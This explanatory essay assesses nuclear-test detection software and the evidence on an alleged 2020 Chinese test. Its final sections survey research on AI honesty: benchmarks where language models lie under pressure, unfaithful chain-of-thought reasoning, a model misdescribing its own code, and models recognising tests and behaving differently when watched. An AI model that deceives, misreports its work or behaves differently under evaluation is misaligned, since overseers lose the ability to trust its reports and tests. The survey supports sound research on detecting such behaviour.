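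Real nuclear tests can't establish whether a detector is competent, because there have been only six since 2006, all in North Korea. Global Association detected all six, so NET-VISA has to do at least as well. But so few cases leave the miss rate very uncertain, and they are a poor guide to tests in other kinds of rock or at other distances from the stations.

Natural events in unusual places are a possible substitute for nuclear explosions in testing a detector. Moore and Russell collected 24 events from early 2008 that were more than 50 km from any earlier one in their records. Global Association found six of them, and SIGVISA also found six at the same precision. At its most sensitive, SIGVISA found another six that every other system using the Vienna network had missed. That is encouraging for the new method, but the sample is small, and detecting earthquakes in unexpected places is not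 the same as detecting explosions.

Developers can also simulate difficult cases. In 2019 Le Bras and colleagues planned to test NET-VISA on a simulated explosion during a long series of nearby aftershocks, and on another in the part of the world where the network is least sensitive. The first would imitate a government that waited for an earthquake to hide its test. These cases would test competence more directly than another year of earthquakes, although the simulated signals can only be as realistic as the assumptions behind them. Tomuta's test on man-made events from quiet regions used real signals, but most of those would have come from chemical explosions.

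The overall measures give no extra weight to any of these cases. When the developers chose 60 days as the learning period, they gave a false event one tenth the weight of a missed one. That ratio is sensible for an analyst's workload, but it means that missing an explosion in a desert counts no more than missing an aftershock in Japan.

An average can also hide important errors in depth. Above magnitude 4, NET-VISA placed many more events at depths between 100 and 300 km than Global Association did, but the analysts' list did not show a matching increase at those depths. Some of the extra events may have been shallow ones that the software placed too deep. That mistake would be more dangerous than the opposite one, because an event at that depth looks natural. Placing a deep earthquake near the surface only gives an analyst something to correct.

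Performance also varies by region, and nobody has fully explained why. Between July 2018 and September 2019, NET-VISA built 2.16 times as many events as Global Association in the eastern Mediterranean, compared with 1.16 times as many worldwide. It linked 5,050 detections from a single auxiliary station on Crete to events in the region, while Global Association used that station only 331 times. Analysts confirmed at least some of the extra events. The developers' best guess was that NET-VISA built more events there because it makes more use of auxiliary stations. If so, its advantage in a region may depend on one or two instruments, and operators should measure how much its performance drops when those instruments fail.

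### Answering the sceptics

NET-VISA uses standard physics and its results can be inspected, so much of the criticism from outside experts, who called it "not physical" and a black box, was wrong. It predicts travel times with the same standard model of the Earth as Global Association and uses the same relation between a wave's strength and the distance travelled. From data, it mostly learns how far real measurements depart from those predictions. It also stores a score for each event and for each detection attached to it, so a seismologist who doubts an event can see which stations support it and how strongly. Global Association's many hand-set parameters are arguably harder to interpret.

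The experts had a better case about the learned quantities. Three years after the centre began running the software in parallel, its developers still listed a better physical understanding of these quantities as future work. If a station's typical timing error changes from one season to the next, seismologists want to know whether the ground has changed or the software has learned from a few weeks of bad data.

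Tomuta's team published the code and explained individual events, which could answer the complaint that the model was a black box but could not show that it worked. Running NET-VISA in parallel with the old system was a better test, because analysts could reject its extra events one at a time without giving up the old list. The centre also learned how often its own experienced staff agreed with the software, which mattered more to a sceptic than its developers' opinion.

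Experts later feared that an error in the weekly relearning might disrupt operations. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues describe a solution: learn the probabilities from about ten years of data and keep them fixed for a year or more. In a test on eight weeks of data, this raised overlap with the analysts' full list from 77% to 78%. The 78% is not comparable with the earlier 86%, because the full list includes smaller events than the reviewed bulletin does.

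A program with fixed probabilities stays the same long enough to build up a record. That is a better reason to adopt one than an improvement of one percentage point over eight weeks, which is not a strong reason to change anything. The disadvantage is that a ten-year average will react slowly when a station gets new equipment.

*Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports that by June 2023 the centre was testing a version of NET-VISA set up to run the whole automatic chain. Until then, NET-VISA had depended on Global Association's early lists to request data from the auxiliary stations, so the live comparisons had not shown how it would perform alone.

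Working Group B had to decide whether to replace Global Association. The Norwegian research institute NORSAR describes it as a technical body that brings together the 187 states that have signed the treaty. Its waveform experts considered six presentations on the plan. The group then approved NET-VISA, with the long-term probabilities, as the new starting point for the analysts, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), but this approval only permitted the change and did not put it into effect.

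The software package for national data centres also includes a version of NET-VISA, according to *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future* (Keda, Graham and Villagrán, 2025). This helps a small state do its own processing, but its copy is not an independent check on the version used in Vienna.

### Rating what is known about a detector

An official would have to read a decade of conference posters to judge whether all this testing was enough. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), who work mostly at the American nuclear weapons laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, offer a shorter form of evidence in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*. They use "trust calibration" to mean that users should trust a system as much as it deserves and no more, which is close to appropriate reliance.

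Their model rates a system on five dimensions, each at one of four levels. At level 1, nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that would help a user. Level 2 requires basic steps, level 3 a systematic analysis, and level 4 a comprehensive one that also considers how people and the system work together. To reach a level, the system must meet all of that level's requirements. For the performance dimension, level 2 requires results on a task similar to the user's. Level 3 requires systematic results on the user's own task, with some estimate of uncertainty, and level 4 also requires measuring how well users do with the system's help.

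The ratings describe how much people know about a system rather than how good it is. A detector that misses half of all events can receive a high rating for performance if careful tests have established that it misses half.

Steinmetz and colleagues rated a group of PhaseNet models for use by a seismologist on stored recordings of Italian earthquakes. These neural networks classify parts of a seismic recording as noise or as the arrival of a particular type of wave. For contrast, the team also rated ChatGPT, running GPT-4, as a source of answers about nuclear science for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements.

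| Dimension | What it covers | PhaseNet | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | How well people know the system's accuracy on the task | 3 | 2 |
| Bias and robustness | Systematic errors, and stability when data or conditions change | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | Whether users can understand and predict the results | 2 | 1 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse and tampering | 1 | 2 |
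| Usability | The interface, training and documentation | 1 | 3 |

PhaseNet did best on performance because its developers had tested it on Italian data and estimated the uncertainty by training several versions. It found about 80% of the arrivals, give or take five percentage points. It reached only level 1 for bias and robustness because level 2 requires measuring both, and researchers had measured some of its biases but not its robustness. It scored low on usability because users need to know how to program.

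Adding up the columns would mislead the official, because ChatGPT would get 10 points and PhaseNet 8, although only PhaseNet has systematic results on its own task. She should decide in advance which dimensions matter for her purpose and set a minimum for each. For a test detector, a convenient interface can't make up for not knowing how the detector behaves in a region with no past earthquakes.

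Steinmetz and colleagues did not rate NET-VISA, but under their definitions its performance level would depend on the task. If the task is to build seismic events for analysts to review, the years of parallel running come close to satisfying level 3, and an uncertainty estimate for the overlap figures would complete it. If the task is to find a small, secret nuclear explosion, almost all the evidence about NET-VISA comes from similar tasks, which is the definition of level 2. The assessor has to write down the task before rating anything, so the member states should agree on its wording before they ask for a score.

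## What follows when the detector reports nothing, or something too small to identify?

A detector's detection limit is the size below which it can't be expected to notice or identify an event. Robert Floyd puts the limit of the network that serves Vienna at an explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. In practice, the chance of noticing an explosion falls gradually as explosions get smaller, and it starts to fall at larger sizes in places far from the best stations.

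An empty list is evidence against a test only in proportion to the chance that the test would have appeared on it. Let d be the probability that the network detects a test of the kind in question. Silence can come about in two ways. Either there was a test and the network missed it, which has a probability of P(test) × (1 − d), or there was no test. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, Bayes' rule gives:

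P(test | silence) = P(test) × (1 − d) / [P(test) × (1 − d) + P(no test)]

In terms of odds, the rule is shorter:

odds of a test after silence = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour tested a device last month, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the network detects 90% of such tests and reports nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 90, and the probability of a test falls to about 1.1%. If the network detects only 10% of them, the same lack of a report lowers the odds only to 1 to 10, and the probability is still about 9.1%.

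The value of d has to apply to the tests a state might attempt. A state that wants to hide a test can read the published limit and plan to stay below it. Suppose the government's 10% consists of a 5% chance of a large test, which the network would detect 95% of the time, and a 5% chance of a small, hidden one, which it would detect 5% of the time. If the network then reports nothing, the chance of a large test falls below 0.3%, but the chance of a small one is still 5%.

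Analysts can use earthquakes to estimate d without waiting for explosions. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so analysts can estimate roughly how many small ones to expect from the number of larger ones. If the trend predicts 100 earthquakes of a certain size and the bulletin lists 30, then d is about 30% at that size. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applied this reasoning to more than 5,000 bulletin events from the region around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He found that the bulletin is complete only above about magnitude 4, and that the shortfall grows as events get smaller.

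### Muffled explosions

An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it pushes on them with less force and the waves are weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling. The United States tried it with a nuclear device in a Mississippi salt dome. According to Kitov, seismic stations abroad did not detect a Soviet nuclear explosion in a cavity at Azgir.

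*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 US National Academies report for how much a cavity can weaken the signal. The greatest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in salt, while the report expected a factor of 20 to 40 in rock. Kitov gives a factor of 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-shaped cavities. Dividing and multiplying by these factors gives the figures in the table.

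| Setting | Reduction in apparent size | How large 300 tonnes would look | What would look like 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed into rock | None | 300 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 30 to 60 tonnes | 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 7.5 to 15 tonnes | 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | About 4 tonnes | Up to 35,000 tonnes |

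The last column overstates what a state could hide, because a bigger explosion needs a bigger cavity. Kitov estimates that muffling 1,000 tonnes takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the explosion, 10,000 tonnes would need a radius of about 43 metres. He adds that in hard rock, vaporised material may seep to the surface through cracks and reveal the test, while thick salt can seal it in.

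It is unclear which row fits Lop Nur. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suited to muffling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang writes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock.

### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its testing and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

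Floyd replied the same day in a statement that CTBTO (2026) published. He said the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on that date, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. He also gave the 500-tonne limit.

China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, did not mention the limit. In an interview on 11 February, he said that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). He accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, as President Trump had announced in October 2025 that it would.

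On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details at a Washington think tank. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. According to Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He put the time at 09:18 GMT and declined to say whether the United States had any evidence beyond the seismic readings.

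In a second statement that day, also published by CTBTO (2026), Floyd said the network had detected two very small seismic events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and from these data alone nobody could assess their cause with confidence.

### Are the two statements consistent?

Floyd's two statements are compatible if "consistent with" a nuclear test means "recognisable as" one, because the network recorded two events but could not recognise either as a nuclear explosion. In ordinary English, however, an event is consistent with a test as long as nobody can rule a test out. On that reading the statements conflict, because the first rules out an explosion and the second leaves one possible.

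Floyd also went from saying on 6 February that the network could *detect* explosions of 500 tonnes or more to saying on 17 February that it could *identify* them. "Identify" is more accurate, since the network had evidently detected something much smaller. A station can record a signal that never becomes an event in the reviewed bulletin, which requires three primary stations. The only event that Kitov found in the bulletin for the region that day had a magnitude of 3.87 and occurred more than an hour later.

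Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, says it is unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only in his second statement, and suggests that the Americans may have been in contact with the CTBTO. Another possibility is that the analysts used the exact time, which DiNanno's speech had not included, to work out where to look. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

A careful reader of the first statement could conclude that China had probably not set off an explosion of 500 tonnes or more packed into rock, but almost nothing about a muffled test of a few hundred tonnes, which is what the Americans had described. Floyd had given the detection limit without saying that the alleged test could fall below it. The second statement added that something had shaken the ground at the time the Americans gave. It did not confirm the accusation, but Li could no longer have used it as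 proof that nothing happened.

The same caution applies to other searches that found nothing. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or left no visible mark. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material. But the network also found none after North Korea's 2009 test, which was much larger.

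Even together, several searches that find nothing may be only weak evidence that no test took place. If each of three searches had an independent 10% chance of finding a test, finding nothing in all three would lower a 10% prior probability of a test only to 7.5%. The chances are probably not independent, because a state that built a cavity would also try to hide the work from satellites and keep the gas in.

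### One weak signal

The Norwegian institute NORSAR also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18. Its P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as is often the case with explosions. But in the passages Liang quotes, NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the observations come from a single good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Washington, Vienna and NORSAR agree that something happened, but they don't provide three independent observations, because the signal Yeaw described came from a CTBTO station.

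Yeaw called the signal "quite consistent" with a nuclear test, but that is weak evidence if the signal is also consistent with an earthquake. A likelihood ratio would be more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of small explosions and 20% of small earthquakes produce a signal like this at one station. The signal would then triple the odds of an explosion. Someone who had thought the odds were 1 to 100 would now put the probability of an explosion at about 3%, while someone whose secret intelligence had already made the odds even would put it at 75%. The American officials and the seismologists could therefore disagree without either side misreading the recording.

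It also matters how the Americans learned the time. Kitov, who didn't know the alleged time, searched three days of recordings from the region for signals that resembled those of past events there. This method can find much weaker events than the standard software can. The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, although no analyst has reviewed them. Most fell during the working day and in places with a history of activity, which suggests mining and other industry.

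At 12 events a day, the chance that one falls in any particular minute is about 1 in 120. A signal at 09:18 would therefore be strong confirmation of a test if American intelligence had learned the time from some other source, but the match is not evidence of a test if the time came from the seismic recording itself.

The location doesn't settle the matter either. Osugi puts Floyd's coordinates more than a hundred kilometres from the test site, and NORSAR said that nobody could determine the location precisely. Earlier, in August 1997, American officials at first suspected that an earthquake under the Kara Sea, near Russia's Arctic test site, was a nuclear test.

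The signal is hard to compare with known tests because it is so small. The ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 ranged in magnitude from 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Even the smallest would have moved the ground roughly 140 times as much as an event of magnitude 2.75. Such comparisons work better for larger events. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near the site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of nuclear tests.

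Estimates of the size assume that the event was an explosion. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, gives the State Department's estimate as 10 tons, or 200 to 400 tons if a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40. SWP considers the evidence inconclusive, but argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. That argument is partly circular, because the recording supports only the smaller figure and the larger one assumes that China was hiding a test.

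SWP also suggests that the second signal was the cavity collapsing. A collapse should happen where the explosion did, but Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart. Location errors can be that large for such weak signals, so the explanation is still possible. However, it is hard to reconcile with the American analysis. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes the seismologist Steven Gibbons, who noticed a signal from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one the Americans had lined up with the first waves from earthquakes. If the earlier signal was the explosion, the Americans may have been comparing earthquakes with the collapse.

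If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked for an inspection of the area. Researchers can still improve the evidence for future cases by setting off explosions themselves. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration detonated chemical explosives underground in an experiment to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes it as imitating a muffled test. The experimenters know the explosion's time, place and size, so they can measure how much of it each station picked up.

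### The flash of 1979

Nearly half a century earlier, an American detector produced a much clearer signal, and a White House panel doubted it. On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear fireball flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides it. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, and other evidence had confirmed that every one was a nuclear explosion.

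The panel, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that this flash was probably not nuclear, although it could not rule out a test. The satellite's two light sensors had given readings of the second pulse that differed in an unusual way, and nobody had found confirmed radioactive debris. The panel thought it more likely that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory and Los Alamos thought the flash was nuclear.

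The detector's perfect record was less decisive than it looks, because most of the earlier flashes came from countries known to be testing, so an explosion was already a likely explanation. In 1979 no government had announced a test in that part of the world. But the missing debris was only weak evidence against an explosion, because a small one over a remote ocean might leave little for aircraft to find.

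The physicists Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer reopened the case in 2017, arguing that debris from a meteoroid would mostly have flown away from the sensors' field of view. They also found that the sensors had disagreed in a similar way during confirmed explosions, though later in the pulse. In a second paper, in 2018, they used records of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, which could have grazed under the fallout, and declassified descriptions of underwater sound. They concluded that the three kinds of evidence together strongly indicated a nuclear explosion.

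Suspicion has fallen mainly on Israel, possibly with South African help. President Carter's government would have faced awkward decisions if it had accepted that explanation, whereas China says that the present American government wants a reason to test. An outsider should take such interests into account in both cases, but she can't infer from them what the sensors recorded. No state has admitted to a test in 1979, so nobody can yet mark that case right or wrong in the Vela satellites' record on double flashes.

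## Can a machine be honest?

Even a person's statement can be accurate and still mislead. Robert Floyd's first statement about the alleged Chinese test contained nothing plainly false, but readers could easily take it to mean that no test had happened. Honesty includes at least four qualities, and a machine can have some without the others. Suppose a program classifies an underground shock as an earthquake with 90% confidence and gives the shock's depth as the main reason.

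- The verdict is *accurate* if the shock was an earthquake.
- The confidence is *calibrated* if about nine in ten of the program's verdicts at that level are right.
- The reason is a *true account* if the depth really did most to produce the verdict, so that a different depth would have changed it.
- The report is *free of intent to mislead* if the program didn't select it in order to make somebody believe something false.

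A seismic classifier can be accurate and well calibrated, and can report the true reasons for its verdicts. An operator can check the verdicts and confidence against ground truth. If the reported reason is an event's depth, the operator can check it by changing the depth and running the program again. NET-VISA's explanations are unusually direct, because the scores it stores for each detection are the ones it uses to decide whether to keep an event. When developers add a second program to explain a neural network's verdicts, the explanation can be wrong even if the verdict is right.

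To lie, a machine needs something like a belief that its report contradicts, and a purpose for contradicting it. A seismic classifier has neither, so it can't lie. That is no reason to trust it, because its reports can still be wrong.

### Stating the right degree of certainty

Suppose a program estimates the probability that each candidate event is real. It gives 200 events a probability of 90%, and analysts find that 120 of them are real. If the program were calibrated, about 180 would be real, and chance would rarely shift that number by more than ten. Once analysts know about the error, they can read "90%" as "60%", as long as the program keeps making the same error.

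A common way to score such probabilities is one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It counts a real event as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and a program that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. In the example, each of the 120 real events adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the 80 false ones adds 0.81, for an average of 0.33. The program would have scored better on these events if it had always given 50%, and would have scored 0.24 if it had always given 60%.

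In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability the program states for a group of events and the share of that group that was real. Resolution measures how well the program separates likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's share of real events and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events.

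Suppose the program also gave 800 other events a probability of 5%, and 40 of those were real. Altogether, 160 of the 1,000 events were real, a base rate of 16%. The table compares this program with a corrected version and with one that always outputs the base rate.

| Probabilities stated | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 200 events, 5% for 800 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.104 |
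| 60% for the same 200, 5% for 800 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.134 | 0.086 |
| 16% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

The program that outputs 16% for every event is perfectly calibrated, because 16% of the events are real, but it is useless because it gives an analyst no reason to look at one event before another. The overconfident program is far more helpful, even though it gives the wrong level of certainty for a fifth of the events.

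Rare events make this problem worse. In the invented network with one secret test among 365,000 events, a useless program that gave every event a probability of 1 in 365,000 would get a Brier score of 0.0000027, which looks almost perfect. The detector in that example caught 95% of tests, yet even with calibrated probabilities its score would be only about a quarter of one percent better. An operator who ranked detectors by this score alone would barely notice the difference.

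A program can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated where it matters. Suppose it gives 10,000 events a probability of 10%, and exactly 1,000 are real. Of the 10,000, 100 come from places with no history of earthquakes, and 50 of those are real. The 10% estimate is far too low for this group, but the overall figure is perfect because 9.6% of the other events are real. NET-VISA's location penalty could cause this kind of error.

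There have been too few nuclear explosions to check a detector's calibration directly against them. If a program had given each of North Korea's six tests a 90% probability of being real, six correct reports would still be compatible with a true rate as low as 61%. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that people need to know how reliable a machine is but don't need to trust it morally, though they restrict the argument to machines trained on data with ground truth. The developers of a nuclear test detector can at least state which events a probability is based on, so that readers don't mistake a 90% figure based on earthquakes for one based on explosions.

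### Software built to pass its test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. During a test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody needs to turn the steering wheel. The software checked the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls in full if these matched a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars carrying measuring equipment on ordinary roads.

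The test results were accurate, because the cars did emit that little on the rollers. Regulators wrongly inferred that the cars would emit as little on the road, and more tests on rollers would only have made them more confident of this.

Volkswagen's software carried out the cheating on emissions tests, but the dishonesty was that of people at the company. They wanted the cars to pass, and the company presented the results as evidence of how clean the cars were. The software had no beliefs about nitrogen oxides and no intention of deceiving anyone. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

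An inspector can find a rule like Volkswagen's by reading the code, provided she is given the code that is actually running and no outsider has tampered with it. Reading the code helps much less if the program learned its behaviour from data. Suppose developers train a classifier partly on simulated explosions, because real ones are scarce, and the simulated signals are slightly too clean. The classifier may learn to recognise the simulation instead of the explosion. It would then do well on simulated tests and badly on real explosions, even though no one intended to deceive.

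### Truthful or honest?

Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text. Some people propose using them to analyse warning data. Unlike a seismic classifier, they can produce statements about almost anything, including their own confidence and reasons, and the wording of a question can affect the answer.

The distinction between truthful and honest AI comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). *Truthful AI* defines a truthful system as one that avoids stating falsehoods, and an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. Checking truthfulness means comparing a system's statements with the world, while checking honesty means comparing them with the system's beliefs. A system that holds a false belief and reports it faithfully is honest but not truthful. The paper sets aside narrow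 systems such as image classifiers, a category that would include a seismic program.

Evans and his colleagues think that rules for AI should require truthfulness, because requiring only honesty would leave loopholes. It is unclear what many systems believe, if anything, and a developer could build one whose beliefs nobody could identify. A system that gained from stating a falsehood could satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe it. Evans and his colleagues compare a complicated AI system to a company whose spokesperson repeats in good faith something that her colleagues know is false. We might say that the company has lied, even though she hasn't. A language model that accurately summarised a list of events for a minister would be in the spokesperson's position if somebody had removed an awkward event from the list.

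No system can avoid every error, so "Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to tell. A model that read an empty bulletin and wrote that no test had taken place would break this standard, because the published detection limit shows that the bulletin can't rule out a test.

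### Honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 examples to measure honesty in language models without deciding whether the models really have beliefs. An answer counts as a belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the question pushes the model to answer otherwise.

1. The evaluator asks the model three times, in neutral terms, about some checkable fact. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions test whether the answers fit together.
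2. Separately, the evaluator gives the model a task that creates a reason to misstate the fact, such as an instruction that supplies private information and encourages a false story for the user.
3. A second language model works out which answer each response commits to. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

A model that sticks to a false belief under pressure counts as honest, because whether the belief is true affects only a separate accuracy score.

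Ten well-known models lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. No model in the main comparison gave a plainly honest answer more than 46% of the time, because many responses were evasive or revealed no stable belief. The team's hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic scoring 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87 across 27 models) but less honest (−0.60). In a shorter post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the team says it is confident only that honesty does not improve with scale. Telling models to be honest improved their scores by about 12%.

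Some later scores are much higher. Scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, range from about 42% to about 96%. But the leaderboard counts evasive answers as honest, as well as cases where the model shows no clear belief, and together these make up roughly 25–35% of the total. A model that scores 96% may therefore have given a plainly honest answer only 61–71% of the time. Evasion is better than a lie, but it doesn't help an official who needs to know what the sensors recorded.

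High scores are also far from universal. In May 2026, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* put most of the models it compared at around 45%, against 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises tests in which models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty. This suggests honesty depends heavily on developers' training choices.

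A machine's honesty also depends on settings that can change later. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity, without retraining the model, raised its honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. Another adjustment might lower the score, so it applies only to the configuration tested.

It isn't known how well MASK predicts behaviour in other situations. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game as the player who has to deceive the others, and found no statistically significant relationship. With so few models, the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

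Someone also has to act on a score. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a limit of 50% dishonesty on MASK, then released a programming model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

### Is the stated reasoning the real reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text were a true account of how the model reached its answer, an official could read why it had classified a signal as an explosion, and a seismologist could check the reasoning for mistakes.

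An evaluator can test a model's written reasoning by asking a question with and without a hint at the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint in cases where it changed the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models reported relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. If a signal reached a warning centre with a colleague's note that read "probably a test", a model might agree because of the note but give weak S-waves as its reason.

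Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four that Lanham and colleagues developed. The evaluator can ask for an answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or a page of filler, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it. *Position* (2026) describes changing whatever is cited as decisive in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly, which is closer to how a seismologist would check a classifier.

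*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. On other problems the reasoning can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed. A model's account of a hard calculation is therefore more credible than its account of a quick judgement.

How information reaches the model also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examined 15 models and found that they were more likely to acknowledge a preference in their reasoning when the user expressed it than when it came through a tool, such as a database. A model in a warning centre would receive most of its information through tools.

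Developers are sometimes more confident. Anthropic, for example, describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of the model's subsequent behaviour. A critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that nobody can monitor reasoning that never appears in the text. Both claims could be true, since text can predict what a model will do without including everything that led to it. The critique adds that the evaluators were mostly models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, like that of the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

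A written account is easiest to check when people can compare it with the finished work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes testing a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, on programming tasks. After skimming what the model had written about its solutions, peralice thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged it for cheating. But the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had described by enough to matter.

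### Can a model recognise a test?

Language models can pick up signs that give a test away without anyone having chosen those signs in advance, as Volkswagen's engineers had to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each developer's family did best. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (June 2026), Chow reported that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in recognising tests.

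Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model may not assess whether a prompt is a test unless asked. But a model can also distinguish test prompts from real ones without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found a pattern in each that separated the two.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that conflicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. Other experiments found large effects. In one, described in Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that conflicted with a value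 such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored than when told they would not be. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

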